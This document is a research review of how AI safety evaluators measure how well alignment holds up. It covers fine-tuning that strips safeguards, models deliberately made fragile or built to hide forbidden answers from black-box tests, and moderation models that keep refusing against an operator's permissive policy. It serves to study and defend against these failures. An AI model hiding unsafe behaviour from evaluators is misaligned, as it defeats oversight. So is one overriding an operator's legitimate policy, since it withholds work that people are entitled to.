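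The average over seeds is a fair estimate of what an ordinary user might do to a model by accident. For deliberate misuse, the worst run matters more, because someone who fails once can try again. The starting point of the curve can also be wrong. Before any further training, an early TAR model scored about 25% in the standard question format and over 45% when the questions were in its chat template.

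A durability claim therefore has to specify which changes the evaluator tried. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with nine kinds of modification and many settings for each. It counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model had at least one result above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The paper also cites a review which found that developers often report that their safeguards resist thousands of training steps, but that the best safeguards last only several hundred when outsiders test them.

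### What the base level adds

Suppose an aligned model's refusal rate falls from 95% to 40% during later training and then levels off. The curve is the same whatever the base model does, but its meaning changes:

| Base model's refusal rate | What happened to the gain from alignment training |
|---|---|
| 5% | The model kept 35 of 90 points |
| 40% | The model lost all 55 points |
| 60% | The model lost all 35 points and fell 20 points further |

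In the last case, undoing alignment can't explain the whole fall in refusals, so the new training must have taught the model to comply. Knowing this would help a developer choose a remedy, but it wouldn't change how often the final model refuses.

Evaluators also need the base model to find out whether alignment training made a model more durable than it would otherwise have been. They would have to give both models the same further training and compare the curves. Hossain and colleagues made this comparison between base and post-trained models and found that any difference ran in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. So an evaluator can't assume that alignment training adds durability, or infer the base model's curve from another model family.

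### Why testing outputs can't guarantee durability

To draw a durability curve, an evaluator needs the weights or at least a service that fine-tunes the model. Someone with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. Bakman and colleagues proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no number of prompts can guarantee that a model will stay safe after an update.

Bakman and colleagues begin with a list of forbidden pairs, each a prompt and an answer that the model must not give. A model has static alignment if it gives none of these answers. It is robust to some new data if it still gives none after one training step on those data, whatever the step size. They prove that a statically aligned model can be robust while another model with the same outputs is not. The proof uses the matrix trick described earlier, in which inserting an invertible matrix A and its inverse changes a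 network's gradients but not its outputs. They approximate the model with a simple network, freeze everything except its last linear layer, and write that layer as a product of two matrices. They then insert A and its inverse between the two matrices, choosing A so that one training step produces a forbidden answer.

A small example shows how training on one input can change the output for another. Two networks each take two numbers, a and b, and return a + b:

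| | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | a | b | first + second |
| Network 2 | a + 100b | 100b | first − 0.99 × second |

Both networks are trained for one step on the input a = 1, b = 0 with a target of 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. Their outputs for that input rise from 1 to 1.03. For the input a = 0, b = 1, which was not in the training data, network 1 still returns 1, but network 2 now returns 2. If 2 were the forbidden answer, no test before the update could have shown which network would give it.

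The proof assumes squared-error loss, a single-number output, and at least two hidden units. The network must also make some error on the new data, or the update would change nothing. Bakman and colleagues say that the argument extends to other losses. Under a second theorem, a network with h hidden units can conceal as many as h − 1 forbidden answers that a single update brings out at once.

In the theorem, the matrix A is chosen after the new data, the step size and the forbidden prompt. So for any particular update some network fails, but the theorem doesn't show that a single network fails after every update. Robustness at every step size is also a very strict requirement, because a large enough step can break an ordinary model. In the experiments, an unmodified Mistral 7B stopped working properly after one step of size 0.001.

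For those experiments, Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained fragile versions of two models. These are the percentages of answers to one set of harmful requests that a judge model labelled safe, before and after a single update on 32 harmless examples:

| Model | Before | After general instructions (Alpaca) | After general instructions (Dolly) | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
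| Llama 3.2 3B, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

The researchers used Alpaca examples to make the models fragile. Training on Dolly, a similar dataset, also made the models unsafe, but training on mathematics mostly did not. An evaluator who used only mathematics data for the first point of a durability curve would have judged the fragile Llama safe. More training on Alpaca didn't repair the model, and only 18.5% of its answers were safe after 200 updates. With a step size of 0.00001, the researchers failed to make a fragile model that also passed the safety tests before further training.

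The ordinary Llama barely changed after one update, and the ordinary Mistral lost at most 6.6 points. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that extreme fragility commonly arises by itself, and *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a post about the work, calls this unlikely. The theorem rules out a guarantee from black-box tests, but they can still provide evidence about a model if evaluators know how similar models have behaved after updates. That evidence is weakest when someone may have built the model to pass the tests.

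The base model's outputs wouldn't solve the problem, because if two aligned models have identical outputs, those outputs differ from the base's in the same way. Bakman and colleagues conclude that evaluators must examine the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after an update. A durability curve shows behaviour after an update, but only for the data the evaluator tries.

### Fragile under training, stubborn under instruction

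Safe behaviour can also be hard to change when someone has a legitimate reason to change it. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) studied this from the position of an operator, a company that runs a model on its own platform. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct to act as content moderators and answer "remove" or "allow" for 500 health claims and 500 social media posts. They first gave the models no policy, to see their default answers, and then gave them a more permissive or more restrictive one.

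The override success rate is the share of cases that switched to the answer the new policy favours, out of all the cases where the default was the opposite answer. Alignment inertia is the rest:

inertia = 1 − override success rate

Under the permissive policies, inertia ranged from 20% to 49%. For example, the permissive policy for posts allowed offensive language that didn't dehumanise anyone, but Llama still removed 33% of the offensive posts it had removed by default, and Mistral still removed 18%.

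Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on examples of each policy, and found that this lowered override success in six of eight cases. Three of those six had only about 520 training examples instead of the planned 1,500. These are the results for posts, where the full number was available:

| Model and policy | Override success, instruction only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, permissive | 50.9% | 60.6% |
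| Llama, restrictive | 48.0% | 21.3% |
| Mistral, permissive | 73.4% | 64.0% |
| Mistral, restrictive | 58.1% | 11.6% |

The large falls in override success under the restrictive policy mainly reflect the model learning to leave harmless posts alone, as it was trained to do, rather than growing resistance. The measure counts every post that a model allowed by default, including posts the policy also allows. For Llama, 99 of these 127 posts were neither hateful nor offensive. By the published percentages, the instruction alone led Llama to remove 37 of the 99 harmless posts and 24 of the 28 that broke the policy. After fine-tuning, it removed 5 of the 99 and 22 of the 28.

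The same problem affects the study's most striking figure, Llama's 89.8% inertia under the restrictive policy for health claims. Judging by the percentages, about three in five of those claims were true, and the policy allowed true claims. But Llama removed only 17% of the false claims it had allowed by default, while Mistral removed 83%. That is better evidence of inertia, although Llama may not have known that the claims were false. Counting only the cases where the policy requires a different answer would measure inertia more accurately.

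Models sometimes keep a default behavior when an operator instructs otherwise, but the evidence that fine-tuning strengthens this tendency is weak. The experiments also can't show whether the defaults came from safety training. Testing base models could help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, but Barreto and colleagues leave this to future work.

Instructions and training affect a model in different ways, so resistance to one doesn't imply resistance to the other. An instruction changes only the text the model reads, so its influence depends on what the model has already learned about following instructions. Training changes the weights, and its effect can build up with every step. Developers often want refusals to withstand instructions, since users try to bypass them with prompts.

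Suppose an instruction lowers the log-odds of refusing by 4 in one model and by 2 in another, and that each training step lowers them by 0.02 and 0.1 respectively:

| | Refusal rate at the start | With the instruction | After 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 27% | 73% |
| Model B | 99.8% | 98% | 2% |

Model B's safety training is stronger against a persuasive user, while model A's is stronger against further training. Averaging the two tests would hide this difference, which matters to anyone choosing between the models. An evaluator should report resistance to instructions and resistance to training separately, and say whether resisting was right in each case.

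### Testing for a hidden history

After further training repairs a misaligned model, it can have a normal safety score and still quickly become misaligned again, so Huang and colleagues advise against auditing alignment by behaviour alone. Three other kinds of evidence could help.

The simplest substitute for the base model is the model's training history. If a developer discloses that a model once went through misaligned training, an evaluator knows to test for a relapse and knows which subjects to cover. But the evaluator has to trust the disclosure, and someone who downloads a model from an unknown source may get no history.

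Access to probabilities can reveal a trace that sampled answers miss. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to 2% of test prompts, but one gives a particular unsafe answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 1,000,000. A few hundred samples from each model would probably not include that answer, but an evaluator with access to the probabilities could see the thousandfold difference. The evaluator would still have to know which answers to check, and would need a comparison model to judge whether 1 in 1,000 is unusual. Internal measurements also need a reference. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers could see that the "toxic persona" feature had not fully returned to its original level only because they knew that level.

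A controlled retraining test would give the most direct evidence. An evaluator would take the repaired model and a similar model with no misaligned training, match their safety scores, and give secured copies of both the same further training. If, for example, misaligned answers rose from 2% to 30% in the repaired model but only from 2% to 6% in the other, the repaired model's earlier misaligned training would be a likely cause. The test doesn't require the base model. An aligned version that had the same amount of ordinary training in place of the misaligned and corrective stages would be a better comparison.

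The two models would also need several runs each. *An Emergent Mirage* recommends controlling for data mix and response length. It also tracked gradient sizes and changes in adapter weights, but these didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour, so they can't yet replace the retraining test.

A history of misalignment may not always make the next change larger. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. With one realignment dataset, the first realignment cut the model's unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63, but in later rounds the score settled at about 0.77 and neither misalignment nor realignment changed it much. When the researchers realigned the model on the misalignment data with the good and bad answers swapped, both kinds of training again had less effect as the rounds went on. These scores come from the end of each round,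 whereas Huang and colleagues measured the speed of change from matched starting points. A model could relapse quickly at first and still end up less misaligned than before, so a retraining test should record the model's score throughout training.

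## What can evaluators use when the base model is unavailable?

When the base model is unavailable, the developer might still give evaluators a helpful-only model, which learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, or a checkpoint from earlier in training. If the aligned model's weights are public, evaluators can remove its safeguards or try to recover the base model.

These substitutes can give very different answers to the same question. In the earlier example, alignment training raised the refusal rate of developer A's model from 60% to 95%. The table shows how much A's training would seem to have done if each substitute took the base model's place. The refusal rates for the substitutes are made up:

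| Model compared with the aligned one | Refusal rate | Apparent effect of alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| True base model | 60% | 35 points |
| Recovered model | 45% | 50 points |
| Checkpoint from midway through alignment training | 85% | 10 points |
| Version with safeguards removed | 5% | 90 points |
| Helpful-only model | 0% | 95 points |

The recovered model is fairly accurate in this example, but an evaluator without the base model could not know its error. The helpful-only model is the least accurate, and using it can reverse the ranking of two developers' training. Developer B's training raised its model's refusal rate from 5% to 90%, a far larger increase than A's. Measured against helpful-only models that refuse nothing, A's training would appear to have added 95 points and B's 90.

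### Helpful-only models

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines helpful-only models as models that the developer has post-trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. A developer can make one by training the base model to follow instructions and leaving out the refusals, so no alignment has to be undone. The helpful-only model and the aligned model come from the same base, but neither is an earlier version of the other.

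A helpful-only model is usually better than the base model for measuring dangerous capability, because it reliably tries to answer. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to work through their own biology scenarios with a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice. Such a test would be hard to run on a base model, which only continues text.

Many base models already refuse some harmful requests, so a developer who wants a helpful-only model may have to train it to comply, not just leave out refusal training. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies were vague about how much their test models still refused. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude without saying how often they refused, and Meta had described models as "without guardrails" although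 they still refused some requests. Such refusals can hide capability. If a model can correctly answer 80% of the questions on a test but refuses a quarter of all questions at random, it scores 60%.

Many developers train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. As Bowen and colleagues point out, the model may then never have had its full abilities without safeguards, so the developer has to train a helpful-only version separately. If that training also differs in other ways, a comparison with the aligned model will include those differences too.

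### Earlier checkpoints

Unlike a helpful-only model, a checkpoint is an earlier version of the aligned model, and the developer doesn't need an extra training run to produce it. It is most useful if the developer saved it just before the training stage whose effect the evaluator wants to measure.

Outside testers may get a much later checkpoint. One described as "early" may come from some weeks before release, when the model may already have had most of its safety training. Comparing it with the final model would then make safety training look weak, as in the table above. Tests of this checkpoint may also understate the final model's dangerous capability, because later training can add skills.

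### The safety gap

An evaluator with an open-weight model can make a substitute without the developer's help by removing the safeguards. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, built software for this comparison. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. Ideally, they would measure this with realistic dangerous requests and expert answers, but they know of no such test and think that publishing one could be dangerous. They multiply two simpler scores instead:

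effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The toolkit measures accuracy with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. The questions themselves are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The toolkit counts whichever of the four letters has the highest probability as the model's answer, so it gets an answer even from a model that tends to refuse. To measure compliance, it uses a separate set of 1,111 openly harmful requests about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and another model judges the replies.

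FAR.AI's post *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes chemistry results for Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Larger models answered more multiple-choice questions correctly. The original models tended to refuse dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with most of them. Without safeguards, the product of accuracy and compliance therefore grew with model size, and so did the gap between the two versions. Dombrowski and colleagues report the same trend for biology in Llama 3, and say the gap also grew with size in Qwen 2.5.

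This doesn't mean that safety training works less well on larger models. If removing safeguards leaves accuracy unchanged, the gap is

accuracy × (compliance after removal − compliance before)

Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 90% in both a small model with 35% accuracy and a large one with 70%. The gap is 0.28 for the small model and 0.56 for the large one, although their safeguards were equally strong and equally easy to remove. Much of the small model's gap comes from guessing, which gives 25% accuracy on questions with four options. If accuracy were rescaled so that guessing scored zero, the gaps would be 0.11 and 0.48.

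A large gap can even be a sign of better safety training. If two models both have 70% accuracy and 90% compliance after their safeguards are removed, the one that originally refused everything has a gap of 0.63. The one that originally complied with half of the requests has a gap of only 0.28, although it is the more dangerous of the two as released. A gap near zero could mean that the model knows nothing dangerous, that its safeguards never worked, or that nobody managed to remove them. Evaluators should therefore publish accuracy and compliance from before and after removal, as well as the gap.

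The measured gap is also a lower bound when removal is imperfect. If the large model complies with only 80% of requests after removal, its gap is 0.49, but a better method that reached 100% would give 0.63. Removal can also damage a model's abilities, which lowers the accuracy score. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* acknowledges that the software includes only two removal methods and that its small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do.

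The bound holds only if evaluators have measured the original model properly. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in what people can prompt a model to do, and a determined user can sometimes get past refusals with prompts alone. If the original model complies with 10% of plain requests but would comply with 40% under clever prompting, using the 10% figure overstates the gap. The gap isn't a lower bound on real harm either, because picking the right answer from four options is easier than writing correct instructions.

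An aligned model with its safeguards removed is a poor guide to the base model, since it may still resemble the aligned model in most other respects. That resemblance is useful for measuring capability, because the altered model keeps the skills that alignment training made easier to use.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues proposed that companies report the dangerous capabilities a model has before safeguards are added, its refusals afterward, and how easily someone could get around the safeguards. Where publication would be risky, companies would give the details to government bodies and tell the public only whether a model had crossed a given threshold.

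The two kinds of result matter most when one suggests danger and the other doesn't. A model that has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it might be safe to offer through an API, where users can't get the weights. Publishing its weights would be unsafe, because users could remove the refusals. A model that complies with dangerous requests but knows nothing dangerous may do little harm if released, though the developer should fix its safeguards before building a more capable model.

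Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models that are now old. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions and compliance with 39 open-ended dangerous ones:

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy were the limit for acceptable knowledge, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, and o1 could be released through an API but not as open weights. With a limit of 80%, all four models would be acceptable, though GPT-4o's compliance would still be a warning about later models.

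With 39 questions, 10–15% is only about four to six answers, so the test can't rank the three more cautious models, but GPT-4o's rate is clearly higher. The capability results have a more serious problem. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the released models' knowledge with questions mild enough that the models rarely refused, and they call the result a lower bound. It can show that o1 exceeds a limit of 60%, but not that Claude, at 55%, is below it. Their suggestion that Claude and Gemini might be safe even with public weights would need an upper bound to support it.

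A survey of companies found that few reported test results from both before and after safeguards were added. OpenAI's report on o1 came closest, with detailed comparisons of the two. Anthropic reported capabilities with few refusals but not how the finished safeguards performed, and Google did the reverse for Gemini 1.5. Meta summarized its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in one sentence that didn't specify which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details for either. Government institutes and other outside evaluators mostly tested the finished models.

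A safety argument based only on capability tests or only on refusal tests is likely to be weaker than it looks, because capability tests can miss abilities and refusal tests can miss ways around the safeguards. When the evidence is very strong, one argument seems enough for a single release decision, since a model's refusal rate doesn't matter if it has no dangerous capabilities, and its capabilities don't matter if its refusals are reliable. Bowen and colleagues argue that the second set of results still helps developers and governments prepare for more capable models or for safeguards that fail.

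### What outside evaluators receive

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index describes the access several companies gave outside evaluators, based partly on the companies' own survey answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI provided early checkpoints and the final release candidates. The longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. The deepest access was to a "'Helpful-only' or base model API" with no filters.

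That category combines helpful-only models and base models. A tester with a helpful-only GPT-5 could measure its dangerous capabilities but not how much alignment training had changed its refusals. The base model would be much better for measuring that change, but worse for measuring dangerous capabilities. The record doesn't show which one OpenAI provided. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai gave the same answer for their models, while Google DeepMind gave evaluators Gemini 2.5 Pro with its external filters switched off, which leaves the model's own refusal training in place.

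OpenAI's account of its external testing suggests that evaluators are more likely to get a helpful-only model than a base model. By default, outside testers get models that are ready or nearly ready for public release, and OpenAI grants deeper access, "such as to helpful-only models", when a test needs it. Groups working on cybersecurity and biology tested GPT-5 with and without safeguards, and several others could read the model's reasoning directly. OpenAI doesn't mention giving anyone a base model.

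Testers may not be free to publish what they find. OpenAI reviews and approves their publications, and its sample contract makes outputs confidential if they come from a model version the public can't use. A helpful-only version would normally stay private after the main model's release, so results from it would still need OpenAI's approval. The public may therefore see less of the evidence about what a model can do without safeguards than of the evidence about the finished model.

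OpenAI further trained gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can modify, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside experts to review the method and results rather than repeat the training themselves, because few organisations have the equipment and skills to do so. OpenAI changed the final training process in response to their comments. Such a review checks whether the test was sensible, but it gives weaker assurance than an independent attempt, which might have found a more effective way to modify the model.

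Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort such arrangements into three levels. These are the main kinds of model access at each level:

| Level | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Query the model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read its reasoning; switch filters on and off |
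| 2, grey-box | Also fine-tune the model, see the probabilities of its output tokens and change how it samples them |
| 3, white-box | Also examine and change its internal activity, and train it toward a custom objective |

Helpful-only models fall under the lowest access level because a tester only needs to send them prompts. Producing a durability curve requires level 2 access, and measuring KL divergence from the base model requires level 2 access to both models. Even level 3 may not allow an audit that subtracts one model's weights from another's, because Charnock and colleagues suggest providing deep access through an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The developer would have to run the subtraction itself or let the evaluator run it on those servers.

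Charnock and colleagues think companies can already achieve level 2. They also say that no leading company appears to have given outside evaluators more than 20 working days, and that testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. xAI seems to be an exception, since it claimed in its survey answer to have given more than five weeks of access to Grok 4.

Evaluators can also separate capability from safeguards by testing a version of the model with looser restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable is available to the public, and Mythos, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, is available to approved users. Anthropic ran its main risk tests on Mythos, which should reveal more of the model's dangerous capabilities than tests on Fable would. But Mythos still has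 safeguards, and because the two are the same model, comparing them measures the effect of Fable's added restrictions, not the effect of alignment training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which specialises in studying deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities and safeguards in separate parts. This resembles Bowen and colleagues' proposal, but satisfies it only if the capability tests use a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

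### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Developers of the most advanced models can meet their obligations under the European Union's AI Act in several ways, one of which is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, evaluation teams should get adequate access to a model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The chapter gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate length for most tests. Developers must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone suitable after searching early enough.

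The words "if it exists" allow a developer that never builds a helpful-only model to offer the least restricted version it has, which might still refuse many requests. Other parts of the Code narrow this loophole. Developers must try to bring out a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could, and must recognize that refusals can make capability scores too low. They must also test whether safeguards survive attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning.

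An earlier draft, which Bowen and colleagues praised, required developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. The final text calls for comparing the risk with safeguards to the risk "with the model fully elicited", meaning after a serious effort to bring out everything it can do. For a model that refuses many requests, the two comparisons should be nearly the same.

The Code therefore covers three of the four quantities that people may mean by strong safety training: the final model's safety, the durability of that safety, and the model's capability without safeguards. It doesn't cover the fourth, how much alignment training changed the model, and it never mentions base models. A base model might technically count as the version with the fewest mitigations, but a developer could reasonably say that a helpful-only model serves the Code's purpose better, since the Code is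 about risk.

The same access rule applies after release, when developers should give outside evaluators free access to both the most capable public version and its least restricted counterpart. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying law, including by demanding access to models, was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Developers can also comply with the law without following the Code.

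### Why developers restrict access

A helpful-only model will help anyone who can use it, including a dishonest evaluator or someone who steals an evaluator's password. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who uses one to carry out a cyberattack. Deeper access also threatens trade secrets, since token probabilities can reveal details such as a model's size. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Bowen and colleagues add that making a helpful-only version outside the usual training process creates another sensitive model for the company to protect.

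Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts to list seven kinds of risk, including model theft, tampering, stolen credentials and access that continues after a test should have ended. Google supported the work, and the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published it. Hurel and colleagues conclude that, without shared standards, developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information they need.

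Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage similar risks. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts, record what they do, and hold the most sensitive tests on site. These measures take staff time, but restricting access also carries a risk, because an evaluator who sees only a model that refuses may miss a dangerous capability before release. The reply is most convincing for prompt-only access, where the developer can log every request and end the session. It is less convincing for white-box access to closed models, which Charnock and colleagues say outside evaluators had not yet tried.

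The misuse argument is also much weaker for models with public weights. Anyone can already remove many of their safeguards, so refusing an evaluator a helpful-only version does little to stop criminals from getting one. Developers might still withhold the base model for other reasons. It could help competitors, for example, or reproduce copyrighted text, as gpt-oss-20b-base did with passages from books.

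An evaluator could measure the effect of alignment training on refusals without the base model's weights by sending the same harmful requests to the base and aligned models through an API. This would require no deeper access than OpenAI already gives to helpful-only models. If API access were too sensitive, the developer could run the evaluator's test itself and publish the base model's refusal rate along with the prompt format. Outsiders would have to trust the result, but its possible errors would be easier to understand than those of a recovered model.
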